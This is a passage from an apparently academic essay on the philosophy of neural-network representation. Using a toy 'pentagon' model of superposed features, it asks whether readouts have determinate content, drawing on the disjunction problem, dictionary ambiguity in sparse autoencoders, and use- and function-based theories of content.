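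This weaker kind of information is enough for a later layer, which only has to make good use of the readouts it receives. An engineer who wants to establish from a single firing that a text is in French is closer to the woman with the bag. If the readout makes French 98% probable, the engineer has strong evidence, but can't combine that conclusion with nine others like it and treat all ten as settled.

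## Whether a feature in superposition has determinate content

When the pentagon's first readout fires at a threshold of 0 and features are rare, feature 1 is on only about a third of the time. Something more complicated is certain, though. Number the features in order round the pentagon, so that 2 and 5 are the neighbours of feature 1 and 3 and 4 are the far features. The readout fires on 15 of the 32 possible inputs, namely those for which

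$$(1 \text{ is on, and } 3 \text{ and } 4 \text{ are not both on}) \;\text{ or }\; (2 \text{ or } 5 \text{ is on, and neither } 3 \text{ nor } 4 \text{ is}).$$

By Dretske's definition, the firing carries the information that this disjunction is true, provided that the disjunction was not already certain. If the firing indicates the disjunction, the readout never gives a false alarm. When only feature 2 is on, the readout of feature 1 fires, but the disjunction is still true. Any deterministic readout can be given a content of this kind, because its firing guarantees that the input is one of those that make it fire. Under a theory that assigns contents this way, no firing can be a mistake.

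Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state is about whatever causes it, then it is about flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply it to machine learning and argue that measuring how activations vary with inputs can't solve it, because a state varies with many things and the measurement doesn't show which of them the state represents.

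In superposition, the mechanism behind the problem is known. Nobody can list everything that might set off the frog's neurons, but the overlaps in the pentagon show exactly which combinations of features set off the readout and how much each feature contributes. With thousands of features, the list would be too long to write down, though the weights would still determine it. But even with a complete list, we couldn't tell from it which entry is the target and which are errors.

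Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the detector fire only when feature 1 is on. But its firing also guarantees that the far features are both off, or that only one of them is on, together with both neighbours. So a detector can have no false alarms and still indicate more than its target.

Zalabardo (1995), in *A Problem for Information Theoretic Semantics*, describes a common remedy. A cow in bad light may cause someone to think "horse", so theorists count only what would cause the thought under suitable conditions. For the pentagon, an obvious condition is that only one feature is on at a time. This rules out false alarms at a threshold of 0.4, where they require both neighbours, but not at a threshold of 0, where either neighbour alone gives a readout of 0.309. The conditions would then have to specify that features 2 and 5 are off, and it is hard to see what could justify that except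 having already decided that the readout is about feature 1.

Fodor's own solution was that cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, and not the other way round. The pentagon's weights contain no such dependence. If feature 1 lost its effect on its own readout, feature 2 would still add 0.309 to that readout. The training history does contain one, since training would not have produced this readout without feature 1 but could have produced it without feature 2. But Fodor wanted the dependence to hold between present laws, whatever their history.

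### Firings, readouts and vectors

The content of the firing is the disjunction, and other signals in the layer indicate other things at the same time.

| Signal | What it indicates with probability 1 |
|---|---|
| Readout 1 is above 0 | The disjunction above |
| Readout 1 is exactly 0.309 | Feature 1 is off, one neighbour is on, both far features are off |
| The activation vector | Feature 2 is on and the other four are off |

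The readout's firing looks like a false positive for feature 1, but its exact value carries the information that feature 1 is off. Whether the layer misrepresents feature 1 depends on whether the vehicle, the state that bears the content, is the firing or the exact value.

Zalabardo argues that informational theories must specify which properties of a state count toward its content. He imagines a box in someone's head that receives an inscription of "horse" when she judges that something is a horse, and of "hornet" when she judges that something is a hornet. If the shared property of beginning with "hor" counts, each inscription is about horses or hornets, even if only horses ever produce "horse" and only hornets ever produce "hornet". Being above 0 is a shared property of this kind, since feature 1 alone gives a readout of 1 and feature 2 alone gives 0.309. So part of the pentagon's disjunction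 problem comes from describing the readout too coarsely.

An exact description has the opposite fault. A readout of 0.5 indicates that feature 1, one neighbour and one far feature are all on, which is much more than that feature 1 is on. Feature 1 can be on at nine different readouts. To obtain a state that indicates feature 1 and nothing else, one would have to group eight of them, running from −0.618 to 1.618, and skip the values in between that occur when it is off. (The ninth, 0, is ambiguous.)

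Zalabardo describes a parallel case in which Mary uses the word "red" exactly as other people do, but dark red and light red things affect her brain in ways that have nothing distinctive in common. A theory that doesn't group the two kinds of brain state together implies that her word "red" is ambiguous.

Such a grouping is hard to justify without circularity. The eight readouts belong together because feature 1 is on in all eight cases, but the theory was supposed to derive that content. Zalabardo considers grouping states by their functional role, meaning what causes them and what they cause. But every state has many roles, and some differences between them are irrelevant, as when Mary says "red" more loudly for dark things. Some similarities are misleading, since thoughts about rivers and thoughts about money can both make someone say "bank". He suspects that anyone who could pick out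 the relevant roles would already know the contents, leaving nothing for information to explain. He calls this the preemption problem.

Researchers often use "feature" both for what a network encodes and for the state that encodes it, an ambiguity that Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models*. This obscures the choice of vehicle. Harding is more explicit in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. She takes the vehicle to be a pattern of activations, meaning the set of activation vectors that a layer produces for all the inputs in a task. On this view, the vehicle is neither a firing nor a readout, and the rest of the network determines which differences between the vectors matter.

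### Different dictionaries for the same activations

The directions can also be chosen differently. Thirty of the pentagon's 32 inputs produce nonzero activation vectors, and these all lie along ten rays, which are the five feature directions and their opposites. A dictionary of these ten directions can therefore reconstruct every vector with at most one active unit, whereas the original dictionary uses one unit for each feature that is on.

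When features 1 and 2 are both on, for example, their directions add up to a vector of length 1.618 that points directly away from the direction of feature 4. In the five-direction dictionary, this vector is represented by two units with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. In the ten-direction dictionary, it is represented by one unit with a value of 1.618. The total is never larger in the ten-direction dictionary, so that dictionary is at least as good on every input by the measure that sparse-optimization decoders minimise.

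But its units have different contents. The unit along the direction of feature 1 has a value of 1 when feature 1 is on alone, 0.618 when only the two neighbours are on, and 1.618 when all three are on. The vectors themselves don't show that this description is wrong, and the experimenter knows that there are five features only because she put them there. The frequencies of the vectors do suggest five independent features, but this assumes that features are independent, and real features often aren't.

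Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the dictionary is ambiguous even without overlap. Suppose one feature is that a word begins with S and another is that it is the word "short", so the first is present whenever the second is. If their directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular, the layer produces only 0, $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary of $w_1$ and $w_2$ reconstructs all three perfectly, and so does a dictionary of $w_1$ and $w_1 + w_2$. The second dictionary needs only one active unit for "short" instead of two, so a training penalty on the units' activations favours it. Its first unit then indicates that a word begins with S but isn't "short".

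Autoencoders trained on real models also differ from one another. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, 94% of the units in one autoencoder had a close match in another that differed only in its random start. Another study found that the units that don't reappear in a second run are concentrated in subspaces that do, much as two different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

A plausible label is weak evidence that a direction is the right one. In a study of the language model BERT, annotators looked at the sentences with the highest readouts along various directions. They found a common pattern for 82% of random directions and for 80% of the model's own coordinates, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. Landau and Keren add that larger models have more accidental correlations between activations and properties.

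These results show that activations alone don't determine a dictionary. The network's states could still have determinate content, because two dictionaries that fit the same activations can lead to different predictions about what later layers will do.

### The argument from connectionism

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more drastic conclusion from shared storage. They trained a small network to judge whether each of 16 propositions, such as that dogs have fur, was true. Every weight helped to store all 16, and no separate part or state of the network stood for any single one. We ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states, any of which can cause an action while the others play no part. They argued that if human memory works like this network, there are no beliefs in this ordinary sense.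 At about the same time, Tim van Gelder described superposed representation as using the same resources to represent several different things.

Templeton and colleagues classify superposition in today's sense as a subtype of distributed representation, the kind of storage this argument is about. But sharing neurons matters less than the argument suggests. Features with perpendicular directions can share neurons without interfering, so their directions can serve as separate vehicles even though the neurons can't.

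Overlapping directions remain partly separable. Turning on feature 1 always adds the same vector, $w_1$, to $h$, so subtracting $w_1$ shows what the layer would have done without feature 1. If features 1 and 2 are on and the threshold is 0.7, subtracting $w_1$ lowers readout 1 from 1.309 to 0.309 and stops it from firing, so the firing depended on feature 1. At a threshold of 0, the readout would have fired even without feature 1. It therefore makes sense to ask which encoded feature was responsible for an effect in the pentagon, a question that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought had no answer for their network. Their argument also concerns what the weights store over the long term, not what the activations encode about one input.

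The argument leaves a difficulty, because $h$ is only a sum and nothing in it shows which part came from feature 1. We need the right dictionary to know what to subtract. Yetman cites evidence that large models can superpose individual training examples as well as general features, so a direction might stand for one memorised text.

### What later layers respond to

How later layers use an activation vector may determine both the vehicle and the content. Millière and Buckner find that naturalistic theories of content have converged on two conditions. The information condition requires a state to reliably carry information about what it represents. The use condition requires this information to guide later processing in a way appropriate to what is represented, so that altering the state changes the system's behaviour intelligibly.

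They give the example of a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Probes can read the state of the board from its activations. When researchers altered the activations to encode a different state for one square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Harding's first two criteria are close to these conditions. A pattern of activations must bear information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. The third is that misrepresentation must be possible, at least in principle. Yetman instead offers four jointly sufficient conditions: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

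Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because a representation's correctness doesn't always match its user's success. Someone who reads an accurate map upside down can get lost, and a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them. This is a fair objection to explaining every failure by misrepresentation, but a theory without any standard of error can't solve the disjunction problem.

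The information condition excludes almost nothing in the pentagon. Yetman counts any mutual information above zero, though he expects useful states to carry much more. At a threshold of 0 and $p = 0.01$, whether readout 1 fires gives on average 0.054 bits about feature 1, 0.051 bits about each neighbour and 0.0001 bits about each far feature. All five features meet the condition, so which of them the readout represents has to depend on how it is used.

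Suppose that feature 1 is being in French, its neighbours are being in Spanish and being in Italian, and the far features are being in Finnish and being in Korean. A later layer might respond to a firing by making the French word "avec" more probable as the next word. That suits French but not Spanish, so the way the layer uses the firing is a reason to take French as its content and to count a firing on Spanish text as an error. In another network with the same readout, the later layer might instead make words of Latin origin more probable. That suits all three languages, so the better description of the content is the disjunction, something like "in a Romance language", and a firing on Spanish text is not an error.

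A later layer that receives only the firing reacts in the same way whatever caused it. In that sense, both networks respond to the disjunction, and how later layers use the firing gives no reason to prefer French in the first one. The reason to prefer French is that making "avec" more probable is *appropriate* for French. Appropriateness isn't a causal relation, and it requires a standard, such as whether the response improves the network's predictions.

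Use may also give one readout several contents. If a single network contains both later layers, one uses the readout's firing as a sign of French and the other uses it as a sign of a Romance language. Harding's criteria allow this because they make representation relative to a task. Yetman prefers contents that hold across tasks, objecting that a map of Toronto should explain how someone gets around the whole city, not one particular trip. His four conditions don't require a single content, so on his view the shared readout may count as representing both French and Romance languages in general.

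The use condition is better at excluding information that nothing uses. Shi and colleagues report a proof that, in wide enough networks with suitable random weights, a linear map can approximately read off whether any two given sparse features are on together. A probe would find these combinations even though the network is untrained and no later layer uses them. Such a network would represent every pair under the information condition alone, but not under the use condition.

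### What training selected

Dretske's later theory makes error possible by giving states the function of indicating something. Millière and Buckner say that naturalistic theories typically appeal to function in this way. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex that detect edges. Evolution selected these neurons because their activity correlates with edges, so detecting edges is their function. If they fire without an edge, or fail to fire when there is one, they misrepresent.

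Learning can also give something a function. Training adjusted the pentagon's weights so that the first output would match the value of feature 1, which gives the readout the function of indicating feature 1. If feature 2 alone makes the readout fire, that is then an error, even though every part of the network is working as training left it.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) mentions another way to allow for error, which is to adopt a notion of information on which information can be false. On weaker theories of information, a firing can carry information about a feature that is absent. But it then carries information about many features at once, so these theories still need something like a function to determine which of them counts.

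Training may have selected the disjunction. In the network that predicts words of Latin origin, Spanish and Italian texts contributed to the readout's success in training, so there is no reason to leave them out of its function. This is common when features are correlated. If the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" improved the reconstruction of "Christmas", training may have preserved the overlap for that reason, and a firing that "December" helps cause is not simply a malfunction.

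Fodor raised a more general objection in 1990. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports it, appeals to function leave content unattractively indeterminate. If every small dark moving thing in the pond was a fly, catching flies helped the frog's ancestors exactly as much as catching small dark moving things, so selection can't have favoured one over the other. Similarly, if all the French texts in the training data came from one newspaper, training can't have given a readout the function of indicating French rather than that newspaper.

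Interference usually creates a case that is easier for a theory of function to handle. Spanish texts do occur in training, and when the French readout fires on one, the prediction error rises or falls. The training data therefore include texts that fit the disjunction but aren't in French, whereas the small dark things in the pond are all flies. Some combinations, such as the one in the English auction catalogue, never occur in training, so a defender of functions can say that they are not part of what the readout is supposed to indicate. This doesn't settle whether the readout indicates French or the newspaper, but that problem would exist even if the directions didn't overlap.

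Harding notes that some philosophers who accept functions do not count it as misrepresentation when a system works normally in an unfavorable environment. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has correctly detected a small dark moving thing. By the same reasoning, the content of the pentagon's readout would be the disjunction, because the readout works normally when feature 2 sets it off. Anyone who holds that the content is "feature 1" has to reject this view and say that the readout's function depends on why training kept it, not on everything it normally responds to.

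Making function depend on history also leads to a well-known puzzle. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp accidentally assembles an exact duplicate of a person. As Landau and Keren explain, the duplicate's internal states have no history of selection, so on a strictly historical theory they have no content. They favour Nicholas Shea's answer, that these states would start to acquire content once the duplicate learned from feedback. If lightning assembled the pentagon's weights and nobody trained the network further, its readouts would correlate with the five features exactly as a trained network's do. But without learning from feedback, on Shea's theory, they would have no function and could not misrepresent anything.

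Functions can also come from designers, as Millière and Buckner allow for some artificial systems. A researcher who trains a probe to detect French gives the probe that function. The language model's own activations don't get the function from the probe, and they don't get functions from the units of an autoencoder that someone later trains on the model.

It can also be unclear whether a feature's content concerns the text or the world, though this ambiguity doesn't come from overlapping directions. Being in French is a property of the text, and training on next-word prediction rewards a network for detecting it. A readout for the Golden Gate Bridge, however, might indicate the bridge or only text about it. Millière and Buckner doubt that next-word prediction alone can give a state the function of indicating things outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that further training on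 human preferences can, because it selects states for contributing to factually accurate answers.

### Content that nothing extracts

One could avoid the disjunction by treating the whole activation vector as the vehicle of content. In the pentagon, the vector determines which features are on for 30 of the 32 inputs. A defender of determinate content can therefore say that the layer indicates feature 2 alone when only feature 2 is on, regardless of what any single readout does.

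The vector indicates too much, like the vector that carried the information that a French text had eleven commas, so it gives no reason to single out the five features. It carries determinate information about the input, but "feature 2 is on" is not its content in particular.

Baker and colleagues distinguish information that a system could use from information in a format that it can use easily. The retina's output carries information about which objects are in view, but the brain has to process that output much further before a simple linear readout can recover the information. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory makes a related distinction between the dimensions along which a medium can vary and the dimensions to which operations on it are sensitive. A medium can gain more of the first kind without gaining any of the second. The exact readout in the pentagon varies in many ways that do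 not change the result of applying a single threshold.

Combining all five readouts does not always identify which features are on. At a threshold of 0, the pattern of firings depends only on the vector's direction, so the 32 inputs produce only eleven patterns, including the one in which nothing fires. If only readouts 5, 1 and 2 fire, then feature 1 may be on alone, its two neighbours may be on without it, or all three may be on. Feature 1 is almost certainly on if features are rare, but at $p = 0.5$ the probability is only two thirds. A later layer that receives only the firings therefore cannot tell which of the three possibilities holds, although the vector itself excludes two of them. Whole-vector content is relevant to the network's own representations only if a later layer is sensitive to the vector's length as well as its direction.

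### Separating French from Romance languages

An experiment can help decide between a target and a disjunction. Millière and Buckner describe a starting point using grammatical number. Suppose a model wrongly gives a singular subject a plural verb, and a probe classifies the activation pattern as plural. A researcher then shifts the pattern until the probe classifies it as singular, leaving the other encoded information intact. If the model now chooses a singular verb, that is defeasible evidence that it had misrepresented the subject's number. Millière and Buckner stress that this test presupposes a standard of correctness and a candidate content.

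Superposition makes it harder to preserve the other information. The pentagon's activation vector has only two numbers, so any change that lowers readout 1 also changes at least three of the other four readouts. A cleaner intervention leaves the vector unchanged and switches off the firing where a later layer receives it.

A researcher could test the French readout by collecting texts on which it fires, some in French and others in Spanish or Italian. She would switch off the firing on each text and record whether the model's predictions get better or worse. If the model uses the firing as a sign of French, switching it off should make predictions worse on the French texts and better on the others. If the model uses it as a sign of a Romance language, predictions should get worse on all of them. Switching off an unrelated readout of similar strength would show how much of the change comes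 simply from disturbing the network.

For the pentagon, we can compute the result exactly. Suppose the first output equals the readout when the readout is positive and 0 otherwise, and its error is its squared difference from the value of feature 1. Setting the output to 0 increases the error on all 12 firing inputs with feature 1 on and reduces it on all three with feature 1 off. For example, the error rises from 0 to 1 when only feature 1 is on, and falls from 0.095 to 0 when only feature 2 is on. By this test, feature 1 is the target, even though it is off in two thirds of the firings at $p = 0.01$.

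The same output can also be scored against a different target, which is 1 if any of features 5, 1 and 2 is on and 0 otherwise. Setting the output to 0 then increases the error on all 15 inputs, so the test identifies the disjunction. The weights and firings are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the standard of success. For a toy network, that standard is the output it was trained to produce, and for a language model it is presumably prediction error or whatever later training rewarded.

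Shi and colleagues report running a similar experiment on the language model Gemma-2-2B, which had to name the first letter of a word. On the word "short", an autoencoder unit for words beginning with S stayed inactive, while another unit, which anyone would have labelled "short", was active. Switching off the "short" unit lowered the score of the correct letter, relative to the average of the wrong ones, by more than 6, and no other unit had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the unit's direction that lay along the probe direction for S. So later layers were using this unit's contribution as a sign of the first letter, which its label would not have suggested.

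The proposed test can't separate properties that always occur together in the texts a researcher tries, but she can write texts that separate them, such as a French text that could never have appeared in the newspaper. The test can also be inconclusive. If later layers cancel the French firing whenever the Spanish readout fires more strongly, switching off the French firing may make no difference on Spanish texts. In that case, the French firing alone is not the vehicle, and the researcher would have to repeat the test on the combination of readouts that the later layers use.
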